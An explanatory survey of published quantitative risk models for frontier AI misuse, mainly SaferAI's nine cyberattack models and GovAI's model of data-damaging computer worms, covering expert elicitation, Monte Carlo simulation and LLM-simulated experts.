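# Published quantitative risk models for frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

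## What a quantitative AI risk model is and who has published one

A quantitative AI risk model is a structured account of how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, with numerical estimates of the harm's likelihood and size. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the nuclear and aerospace industries, particularly the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Its engineers broke a reactor catastrophe down into smaller events, gave each a probability, and combined these into a probability for the whole catastrophe. Since 2024, nonprofits, universities, AI developers, government bodies and firms have begun to publish similar estimates for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, most of which run on large language models (LLMs). Their work deals mainly with deliberate misuse of AI for cyberattacks, biological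 attacks and fraud.

Regulation is part of the reason. The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced AI systems to model the systems' risks using "state of the art" methods. It does not define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which ones qualify.

### From test scores to harm

Developers already test their systems for dangerous abilities, often with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. Several developers have promised to add safeguards once a system reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. But a score measures only what the system can do, not how many people would use that ability to cause harm, whether they would overcome the other obstacles, or how much damage they would do if they succeeded.

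Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, imagines a study finding that an AI system enables 10% more people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to produce an influenza virus in a laboratory. How much more likely this makes a major epidemic depends on things that no laboratory study measures, such as how many of those people would ever want to cause an epidemic, how many the authorities would stop, and whether the virus would spread once released.

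Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, point out that a test result alone, whether weak or strong, does not establish whether a system is safe or too dangerous. A risk model supplies the steps between the test result and an estimate of risk. It cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, which they leave as a separate question.

Although the evidence about those steps is thin, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) of the nonprofit SaferAI argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that estimating them numerically is useful because the predictions can be checked. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage and yearly damage does not change, something in the model needs fixing. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove.

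### The common formula

Most of the published models are versions of one multiplication:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Each input is a risk factor. SaferAI's nine cyberattack models, presented in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), use exactly these four. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines attackers and attempts into the number of attacks per year. Righetti starts with everyone who has the education and money to attempt an attack, then narrows that population by the shares who could succeed in a laboratory, would escape detection and would actually try. The three approaches differ mostly in how they divide up the inputs, since all of them estimate the number of successful attacks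 in a year and multiply it by the harm each one does.

The table below runs the formula on invented numbers, first without AI and then with every factor 30% higher.

| Risk factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 130 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 13 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 2.6% |
| Harm per success | $50,000 | $65,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $1 million | $2.86 million |

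Raising all four factors by 30% nearly triples the total, because 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 is about 2.86. If AI had raised only one factor by 30%, the total would have gone up by $300,000. Errors compound in the same way, so a modeller who overestimates each factor by 30% gets an answer almost three times the correct one, even though no single error would look glaring to a reviewer.

The probability of success is often itself a product of several probabilities, since an attack may need several steps to work. If an attack has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If each chance is 60%, it succeeds about 8% of the time. When an attacker has several options and needs only one to work, the modeller calculates the chance that all of them fail and subtracts it from one. For example, if two independent options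 have 30% and 20% chances of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%.

### Baseline, uplift and marginal risk

In the invented example, the $1 million is the baseline, which is the estimated risk if attackers had no useful help from AI, or no more than they had at a stated earlier date. Uplift is the change AI causes in the number of attackers, their attempts, their success or the damage they do, here a 30% increase in each. The marginal risk is the risk with AI minus the baseline, here $1.86 million a year.

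Two models could give the same total risk but different marginal risks because they use different baselines. In SaferAI's cyberattack models, attackers in the baseline world have either no AI or an AI too weak to solve even the easiest test task that the modellers consider. Halstead and Righetti, of the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), asked their survey respondents in 2025 to assume no further improvements in AI. GovAI's baseline therefore includes whatever help attackers were already getting from AI by then, while SaferAI's does not.

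Baselines are also getting harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues expect data on unaided attacks to become scarce as attackers build AI into their work in ways outsiders cannot see. The alternative is an uplift study, in which researchers recruit participants and compare how well they perform a task with and without AI. This gives a cleaner comparison, but the participants are volunteers and the task stops well short of an attack.

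### Where the inputs come from

Historical records can supply much of a baseline, at least for cybercrime. They contain very little about new AI systems, so modellers look for a risk indicator, a measurable sign of AI capability from which they can estimate a risk factor. They usually choose benchmark scores, which cost little to obtain and cover many systems. Once the leading systems solve nearly all of a benchmark, its scores no longer show which of them is more capable. Someone must also judge what a given score implies about a risk factor, such as the chance that a criminal group breaks into a company.

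That judgment usually comes from expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical estimates and uncertainty ranges from experts. SaferAI used a two-round version of the Delphi method. Experts first make estimates alone, then discuss where and why their estimates differ and may revise them. The organisers combine the second-round answers. For every quantity, the experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Asking for the extremes is meant to curb overconfidence.

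The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation for power plants, so the method has a respectable history, but its estimates are limited by what the experts know. SaferAI's companion paper *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure and too little to less striking but more common ones. Few people know both AI and the relevant field of attack, so some studies add superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. SaferAI has also tried prompting LLMs to act as experts.

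### Combining uncertain inputs

Multiplying the factors is simple when they are independent, but often they are related. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled, and an attack has two steps. A skilled attacker has an 80% chance of getting through each step, and an unskilled one has a 20% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying the two averages would mean that 25% of attacks succeed. The correct figure is 34%, because most of the attackers who get through the first step are skilled, and they are likely to get through the second step too.

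A Bayesian network handles this with a diagram of variables and their dependencies, in which each variable has a probability distribution. In the example, "attacker's skill" would be one variable, with an arrow to each step. When the modeller gets new evidence about one variable, they can update the others that depend on it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks to turn verbal descriptions of unacceptable risk into measurable levels.

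A network is difficult to use because it needs a lot of information. Going from five variables to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to forty-five. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume that variables are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. A standard network also has no loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

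An expert who is uncertain about an input may give a range, such as a probability between 1% and 10%, instead of a single number that can be multiplied. Modellers turn the range into a distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. If 90% of the results fall between $2 million and $80 million, that range is the model's 90% interval. The results reflect the experts' uncertainty, as well as any bias in their estimates.

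### Means and medians

In AI risk models, the median and mean of a distribution differ a lot. Suppose a modeller thinks that 1, 2 or 12 attacks will succeed in a year, each equally likely. The median, or middle value, is 2, but the mean is (1 + 2 + 12) / 3 = 5 because the one high value pulls it up. Risk estimates tend to be skewed this way because harm cannot fall below zero but can be very high.

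The harm per success may be just as uncertain, with $1 million, $2 million and $12 million equally likely regardless of the number of successes. The nine equally likely combinations then give a harm for the year of 1, 2, 2, 4, 12, 12, 24, 24 or 144 million dollars.

The median of those nine results is $12 million, but the product of the two medians is only $4 million. The mean is $25 million, which equals the product of the two means, 5 × 5. The mean of a product of independent inputs always equals the product of their means, but the same is true of medians only in special cases, such as when each distribution is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. So multiplying the central estimates in a published table may not reproduce the published total, even if all the arithmetic is correct.

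Expected harm is a mean. It is usually the right quantity for weighing costs against benefits because it counts rare disasters, but it also depends heavily on them. In the example, 64% of the mean comes from the single worst combination, and in real models the evidence is weakest for the worst outcomes. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure probably understates the total where extreme outcomes dominate, and they recommend modelling those outcomes separately.

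The "median expert" in a survey is another kind of median, the respondent whose answer falls in the middle of the group. That answer may well be an expected value.

### The publications

Few quantitative AI risk models exist. As recently as 2026, Halstead and Righetti wrote that there was a lack of published work connecting AI's cyber abilities to social harm. The existing models express risk in several units. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little specific guidance on how to present AI risk estimates readably without hiding the uncertainty, and publishers have decided for themselves how to do it.

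Cyberattack models usually estimate dollars of damage a year. An early exception, SaferAI's pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), produced probabilities. Biological models estimate deaths or the yearly probability of an epidemic. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked specialists and superforecasters for the yearly probability of an epidemic above a fixed size. Kim and Potluri's *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) converts an LLM's written answers into expected casualties.

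Developers and legislators have also published numerical thresholds for harm that calls for action, but these do not estimate how likely that harm is. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (its policy on dangerous capabilities) and SB 53 (California's law on frontier AI) each set thresholds both in dollars and in people killed or seriously injured. Other organisations publish indices that score each new AI model in points, and consultancies project yearly dollar losses from fraud and cybercrime.

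| Publisher | Publication | Date | Harm modelled | Unit of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* | March 2025 | AI-assisted cyberattack | Probability |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | Severe harm from AI capabilities | Deaths and grave injuries, or dollars (threshold) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Williams and colleagues | July 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | Probability per year |
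| GovAI | Righetti | 2025 | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | Probability per year; deaths per year |
| State of California | SB 53 | 2025 | Catastrophic harm from frontier AI | Deaths and serious injuries, or dollars (threshold) |
| Johns Hopkins University researchers | Kim and Potluri | November 2025 | Biological or chemical attack by a non-state attacker | Casualties per incident and per year |
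| SaferAI | Murray and colleagues, nine cyberattack models | December 2025 | Economic damage from nine types of cyberattack | Dollars per year |
| GovAI | Halstead and Righetti | 2026 | Economic damage from computer worms that destroy or encrypt data | Dollars per year; probability per year |
| Researchers at Brown University, the French AI safety centre CeSIA and elsewhere | Anterola and colleagues | July 2026 | AI-assisted cyberattacks | Dollars per year |

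## SaferAI's nine cyberattack models: estimating what AI adds

SaferAI estimates that ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms by groups of about ten criminals would do $102 million of damage a year if the attackers had no useful help from AI. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) To estimate what AI adds, SaferAI has to work out how each risk factor changes when attackers have an AI system that reaches a given test score. It first tried this with one factor.

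### The pilot study

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, the pilot from March 2025, describes a scenario in which a criminal group uses deceptive emails to break into an S&P 500 company. It estimates the probability of only one of the scenario's six steps, that a group whose emails have worked then creates and installs working malware. Professional forecasters had put this at 25% without AI.

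SaferAI showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking-competition puzzles. The fastest human team had taken seven minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each task, SaferAI asked what the group's chance would be if this were the hardest task the group's LLM could solve. Of the twenty experts invited, seven answered every question, and SaferAI discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. The remaining five put the chance at 30–35% with the LLMs of the time, and at 40–65% with an LLM that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks.

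The second range is wide mainly because the experts split into two discussion groups that reached different conclusions. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an LLM that could solve such hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much, since writing real malware involves many connected problems, and using an LLM well is a rare skill. On the fourth task, the three remaining members of the first group gave final answers of 55% to 60%, while both remaining members of the second gave 33%. One member of the first group moved from 40% to 55% after the discussion.

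With five people, the average depends heavily on who was in which group. The format may also have raised the estimates, because the experts saw the tasks in order of difficulty, with fifteen minutes for each, and some said afterwards that they had felt drawn to raise their estimate every time. So the pilot is better evidence that experts disagreed about what the same test results meant for a real attack than it is of the size of the uplift.

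### Nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues expanded the approach into a six-step method. Modellers choose scenarios, break each one into risk factors, estimate the baseline, pick a risk indicator for each factor, ask experts to estimate each factor at several levels of its indicator, and combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. Murray and colleagues started with cyberattacks because AI is already raising that risk and the harm is fairly easy to express in dollars. They also intend the method for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI, but not for diffuse harms such as job losses.

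A scenario is a combination of attacker, target and type of attack. SaferAI kept combinations that were realistic, common in past records and different from one another, and in which it expected AI to help the attacker noticeably. It graded attackers on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. The last column of the table shows whether expected damage rose or fell when SaferAI assumed that attackers had the best AI of October 2025.

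| Attacker | Attack | Target | Expected damage with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Invoice fraud by email | Smaller firms, regional banks | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion | Smaller organisations with sensitive data | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Theft and sale of login details | Small and medium-sized firms | Higher |
| Group of about ten professionals | Overloading online services | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Higher |
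| Group of about ten professionals | Ransomware | Small and medium-sized firms | Higher |
| Group of about ten professionals | Ransomware | Large firms | Lower |
| Leading cyber-capable institution | Power cut | Regional electricity company | Higher |
| Leading cyber-capable institution | Power cut | Major electricity company | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage | Large weapons contractor | Lower |

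SaferAI paired the two ransomware scenarios, and also the two power cut scenarios, to see whether AI would let the same attackers take on larger and better-defended targets.

To estimate how likely each attack is to succeed, SaferAI splits it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 goals, such as entering a network or copying data out of it. A goal counts as a step only if failing at it would ruin the attack. The models treat each step as either succeeding or failing, so they leave out partial successes, such as an intruder who gets in but leaves traces that help the victim later.

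### From benchmark scores to risk factors

SaferAI reviewed more than twenty cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had another LLM mark the answers. It kept Cybench and BountyBench, and each risk factor depends on one of the two. BountyBench consists of real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find.

Some of the pairings are weak. SaferAI links ransom size to Cybench because some Cybench puzzles involve encryption, but acknowledges that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark. It found no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, although deception is central to several of the scenarios.

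As in the pilot, the experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an LLM that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. This required ranking the tasks by difficulty. SaferAI ranked the Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has no comparable measure, so SaferAI had an LLM rank its tasks in four ways, merged the rankings and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the result.

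Real AI systems do not solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, so it is hard to place a given system on the scale. For example, OpenAI's Codex agent had solved five BountyBench tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would take the sum past 113, so SaferAI treated Codex as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks. This credits Codex with twelve easy tasks it had not solved and ignores three hard ones it had. If solving a single hard task helps a criminal most, the rule understates the risk.

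### The human experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. It had ten factors to estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, with a written reason for each. To keep the number down, SaferAI left out steps that already had at least an 85% chance of working, since AI could raise that chance by less than a fifth.

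Between the two rounds of estimates, superforecasters led an online workshop in which the experts disagreed about what holds criminals back:

- **Number of attackers.** Most groups of this kind rent their ransomware from a larger gang. Some experts argued that the main obstacle to joining the business is getting such a gang to accept you, which AI does not change. LockBit, once the largest of these gangs, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work without a gang, particularly in countries with weak policing.
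- **Attempts per attacker.** AI could do much of the slow technical work. But a group that attacks more often also attracts more attention, and may not want to.
- **Size of the ransom.** Gangs already set their demands according to what the victim can afford. A few experts thought that AI might help them find more damaging material to threaten victims with.

The experts disagreed much less about probabilities than about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit.

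SaferAI also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across individual experts, so some held unusual views with great confidence. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline and appeared to have overlooked the baseline.

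### Combining the answers

SaferAI turns each answer into a distribution that peaks at the expert's best guess and whose spread matches the expert's range. It uses a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, for probabilities. For quantities it uses a PERT distribution with lower limit *a*, peak *m*, upper limit *b* and mean (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6.

Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and uses that person's estimates for every factor. Suppose one expert expects 2 successful attacks that each cause $2 million in damage, and another expects 10 that each cause $10 million. Their totals are $4 million and $100 million, which average $52 million. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would drop to $36 million. An expert who gives high values for one factor often gives high values for the others too, and mixing the experts would hide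 this.

### Simulated experts

The work on this one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used simulated experts. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an LLM made by Anthropic, five descriptions of imaginary specialists, including a network defender, a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. Each simulated expert received the baseline values, broke the benchmark task into parts, reasoned about how much the same ability would help an attacker, and gave an estimate with a range. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

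*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for this kind of substitution. LLMs were trained on a great deal of technical writing, perhaps enough to give useful probabilities. They are also cheap and fast enough to produce thousands of estimates and to repeat them when threats change. If the estimates are good enough, this would remove the main practical obstacle to detailed risk models.

SaferAI tested this by having the simulated experts estimate the ransomware scenario too. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps multiply, so if the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 55% lower, the estimated total risk would be about one-eleventh as large. In SaferAI's comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than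 ten times the simulated experts'.

Part of the comparison is uneven because the human and simulated experts had not estimated all the same tasks. For the human experts' estimates, SaferAI represented the best AI of October 2025 with a Cybench task that took people 11 minutes, and for the simulated experts' estimates it used one that took 43 minutes. This difference cannot explain the whole gap, because at the highest level of difficulty both groups considered the same tasks and the human experts still expected far more harm.

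The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since all five are the same LLM with different instructions. A second round of estimates did not improve their answers, although it usually helps human panels. They sometimes estimated a lower risk when the attacker's AI could solve a harder task, even though they were told that it could solve all the easier tasks too.

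Eight of the nine results come from an estimator that gave much lower totals than people did in the one case where SaferAI tried both. Nobody knows the true values, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the estimator or the people were more accurate.

### What the models found

Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had the best AI of October 2025. SaferAI had picked scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so this result does not mean that AI makes seven out of nine kinds of cyberattack worse.

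The largest increase was in invoice fraud by amateurs. The simulated experts reasoned that AI could already write personalised emails and collect information about their recipients. For attacks on a major electricity company, they thought AI at the time could offer little help with the hardest technical work, but that an AI able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could help.

SaferAI published its simulated experts' values for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. The next table compares the most likely value of each factor with the baseline. The yearly damage in the last two columns comes from multiplying those values, as SaferAI did to get its $102 million.

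| Risk factor | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Yearly damage | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

On this simple calculation, AI multiplies the damage by about 2.5 at the lower level and by almost six at the higher one. Most of the increase at the lower level comes from a higher probability of success. The chance of success at each step rises only modestly, for instance from 60% to 66% for getting into the network and from 70% to 76% for gaining administrator privileges, but these gains compound over the course of the attack.

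The full simulation gives a much less definite estimate. With the best AI of October 2025, 90% of its results fall between $9 million and $1.75 billion a year, and the most common result is about $103 million. That figure is not comparable with the $102 million baseline, which is a simple product rather than the peak of a lopsided distribution, so their closeness does not mean that AI adds nothing. The simulated experts estimated that the chance of getting into the network could be as low as 18% but no higher than about 93%, and similar ranges for other steps pull the typical result far below the product of the most likely values. The factors of 2.5 and six ignore those ranges, so they are only a rough guide.

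No risk factor was consistently the most important across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor, since the simulated experts expected criminals to hold back because they feared the police or lacked equipment. There was also little sign that AI would help ransomware groups move on to larger firms, as it increased the number of groups attacking small firms but barely changed the number attacking large ones. The results for electricity companies conflicted. More attackers went after the large company, but successful attacks increased more against the small one.

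In almost every scenario, uncertainty grew with the AI's ability. The human experts in particular gave more weight to extreme losses when they considered AI systems that did not yet exist. The pattern was less clear for the simulated experts. For ransomware against smaller firms, their 90% range widened in dollars, to between $30 million and $2.9 billion, but the ratio of its top to its bottom fell from about 200 to about 100.

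### Why AI seemed to reduce risk in two scenarios

Expected damage fell in the scenarios for espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts attributed this to current AI tools getting in the way of skilled attackers and sometimes misleading them. This could happen to a careless group, but a top state unit that found AI unhelpful would stop using it. The simulated experts acknowledged that such a unit could probably limit the problem.

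Another reason, according to SaferAI, is the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Many baseline ranges are lopsided, with a small chance of very high values. The simulated experts saw these ranges but often replied with narrower, more symmetric ones. Suppose the baseline damage is at least $1 million, most likely $2 million and at most $15 million. The PERT formula gives a mean of (1 + 8 + 15) / 6, or $4 million. A simulated expert might raise the most likely damage to $2.5 million to account for AI, but give a range of only $1 million to $4 million. The mean is then (1 + 10 + 4) / 6, or $2.5 million. The modeled risk falls by more than a third even though the expert thinks AI makes attacks worse.

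The two falls are therefore probably artefacts, at least in large part. The same habit lowered individual factors in the scenarios for data theft, stolen login details and overloaded services, but increases in other factors outweighed those reductions. SaferAI could test this explanation by keeping the baseline's spread and asking the simulated experts only how far AI would shift the baseline.

### Assumptions behind the totals

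SaferAI draws a given expert's factors independently of one another. Using one expert at a time and basing several factors on the same benchmark score both preserve some of the correlation between factors. But the model doesn't raise the number of attackers when attacks become more profitable.

SaferAI's models keep defences fixed while attackers improve. SaferAI justifies this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, which may be true for a small electricity company but is less convincing for a large bank. Even if defenders are slower, they still improve, so this assumption makes the estimates too high, especially for dates further in the future.

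The models also assume that every attacker can use all of an AI system's abilities, either by bypassing its safeguards or by using a system with freely downloadable weights. SaferAI considered including the probability of getting such access, but left it out because people could still bypass even the leading systems' safeguards. Without that factor, a developer cannot use the estimates to measure how much its safeguards reduce risk. If only one attacker in five could get full access, roughly a fifth of the marginal risk would remain.

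SaferAI says, however, that its estimate of current uplift was probably too low because it relied on an old test result. The best BountyBench score it could find in October 2025 came from an OpenAI model that was no longer the newest. Cybench scores had also risen quickly, from about 20% for the leading systems of early 2025 to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. For the AI systems of late 2026, the estimates for the hardest tasks are probably a better guide than those labelled as current, though they are also the top of the scale.

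### Detailed or direct estimates

In 2026 a commenter on the forum LessWrong questioned whether all this detail was worthwhile, and suggested describing a new AI system to cybersecurity experts and asking them how much damage it would do in a year. The commenter expected this to give a more accurate total, especially if the experts knew more about the system than two benchmark scores. The experts could also allow for effects that SaferAI's multiplication leaves out. For example, many more criminals will try an attack if it becomes very profitable, firms will spend more on security if they lose enough money, and the easiest victims will run out.

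Jakub Krys of SaferAI replied that the experts in its workshops had found narrow questions easier to answer. He cited a textbook on expert elicitation that points to studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question into parts improved the answers. He admitted that the studies were old and might not apply here, and said it was unclear whether the improvement remains once the modellers have multiplied all the parts together. He also argued that a single total does not show where the risk comes from, which defenders and developers need to know to reduce it.

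Krys had also mentioned that experts reach a consensus more easily on narrow questions, but the commenter thought this a bad reason to prefer such questions. The commenter argued that if experts agree on every part and still disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the modellers combined the parts, and the method hides that disagreement. Krys answered that experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, and that narrow questions make this less likely.

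The pilot offers some support for Krys's concern, but it also shows that narrow questions do not solve the problem. Its question was about as narrow as such questions get, yet two of the seven experts misunderstood it, and others wanted to know how good the company's defences were and how much time the criminals had. If the question had covered all the damage in a year, experts would have had to guess at much more.

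Krys largely agreed with the commenter about profits and defences. He said the models' biggest drawback was probably that they are static. SaferAI could add links between the factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might make the result worse. He was not confident that experts who estimated the total directly would handle these effects any better.

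Other researchers have used the direct approach. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents for the total yearly damage from computer worms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked forecasters about financial losses from cybercrime, and tied many of its questions to specific scenarios of AI progress. Neither settles the argument, because the same experts would have to estimate the same attacks in both ways. SaferAI would like to run such a study and use the direct totals to correct its detailed models, but Krys said it had lacked the time and the money to pay the experts. Until then, the commenter has the stronger case about totals, since SaferAI has no evidence that its own are more accurate. But it would be hard to find out which part of an attack AI helps with most without some version of the detailed approach.

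### Checking the estimates against ransomware data

SaferAI had not compared its estimates with records of real attacks when it presented the models on LessWrong. Ransomware is a natural place to start because several companies publish figures on it every year. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found that ransoms worldwide passed $1 billion in 2023 and fell by 36% to $813 million in 2024. Surveys by the security company Sophos found that the average ransom fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, and that the average cost of recovering from an attack fell by nearly half, to $1.53 million. Meanwhile, Check Point, another security company, reported a 126% rise in ransomware attacks for the first quarter of 2025.

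So attacks seem to have become more common and less costly for each victim. Only the first trend fits SaferAI's estimates, and neither tests them well. Police disrupted LockBit in February 2024, and victims have become less willing to pay, for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. The figures also cover firms of every size, whereas SaferAI's scenario concerns about 100 of perhaps 3,000 criminals in the business. The average cost of an attack can halve in a year, so a 2.5-fold increase due to AI would be hard to detect in one year's total.

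The probability of success would be more informative, since the simulated experts expected the AI of 2025 to change it the most. Measuring it requires counting failed attacks, which criminals do not report and victims often do not notice. Insurers and security companies may hold some of this information, and SaferAI has asked organisations with access to incident data to collaborate.

Outsiders also need the models themselves. SaferAI's technical report contains one complete baseline, for ransomware against smaller firms, and SaferAI promised in its LessWrong post to release all nine models within months. It was already applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. No such yearly loss figures exist for biological attacks, but Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of attacks in recent years limits how high the baseline can be.

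## GovAI's model of AI-assisted computer worms

Halstead and Righetti modelled attacks by data-damaging worms. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself, and a data-damaging worm also wipes, encrypts or corrupts the data on many of the computers it reaches. These attacks are much rarer than ransomware attacks, which are common enough to provide yearly loss figures. Since 2009, only two data-damaging worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, have caused at least $1 billion in damage, and they struck within seven weeks of each other in 2017.

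Halstead and Righetti chose this threat because those two worms may have been the most expensive cyberattacks ever, and because many willing attackers seemed to lack only one skill needed to repeat them. If they are right about that skill, a developer can test for it directly instead of estimating every step of an attack the way SaferAI did. They count only economic damage, and they exclude worms built for spying or for sabotaging machinery and worms that can change their own code after release.

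### The scarce skill

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it works without the victim clicking on or opening anything, lets the attacker run code on the victim's computer remotely, gives the attacker at least an administrator's control, and works against software on more than 10 million systems. They hypothesize that developing an elite exploit is harder than all the other work of making a data-damaging worm combined.

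The price of elite exploits is evidence that lone hackers can't make them. Brokers who resell exploits to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite one. If lone hackers could make them, so many would be for sale that the price would collapse. Halstead and Righetti also had an LLM sort through 287 previously unknown flaws that attackers had exploited since 2020. It identified four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and five from 2025, and they attribute none of the nine to lone hackers of ordinary skill.

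### The leak of 2017

Lone hackers used to launch worms regularly. A dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer lists 17 major worms since 1998, 13 of them from before 2005. Microsoft and other companies then improved email filtering and software updates, and major worms almost disappeared.

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits it had stolen from the US National Security Agency. North Korea used one in WannaCry four weeks later, and Russia used two in NotPetya in June. These were the first major worms in almost a decade. Halstead and Righetti treat the leak as a natural experiment because the supply of elite exploits jumped while attackers' other skills stayed the same.

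North Korea and Russia may have lacked such exploits before the leak. Or they may have had some and saved them for spying, in which case using up the leaked ones was a small loss because Microsoft had already released a fix. Halstead and Righetti are unsure which is true, but in either case elite exploits were scarce even for states.

The same leak suggests that building the rest of a worm is also hard. Anyone could download the exploits, yet no lone hacker is known to have built a comparable worm before most computers had received the fix. Even WannaCry, which a state made, contained many errors. However, a developer of unknown skill used seven of the leaked tools to release the EternalRocks worm within about a month, though it carried nothing destructive. An elite exploit may therefore remove a lone hacker's largest obstacle, but the remaining work may still be a serious one.

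### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

Halstead and Righetti found only one study of NotPetya's cost that explained its method, by Crosignani and colleagues (2023). Eight companies, including the shipping firm Maersk, had reported a combined $1.8 billion in losses. Crosignani and colleagues compared those companies' customers with similar firms that had no link to the victims, and estimated that the customers had lost another $7.3 billion. The total of $9.1 billion is about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

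This estimate could be too high, because competitors will have picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine, where three-quarters of the infections occurred. As a check, Halstead and Righetti start from a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP. They work out a cost per infected computer and adjust it for incomes in other countries, which gives a global total of $2.6 billion. They trust the minister's figure less and settle on roughly $10 billion.

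The WannaCry estimate of about $1 billion is weaker, and it is the bottom of a very uncertain range. GovAI's upper bound is $4 billion, which assumes that each of the 230,000 infected computers cost as much as in NotPetya, about $17,000. GovAI got the $1 billion figure by scaling up the £6 million that WannaCry cost English hospitals, and has little confidence in it. In a footnote, GovAI instead assumes that the world economy suffered in proportion to the health service, and the same £6 million then gives $4.4 billion. A British government estimate of £92 million, treated in the same way, gives $68 billion.

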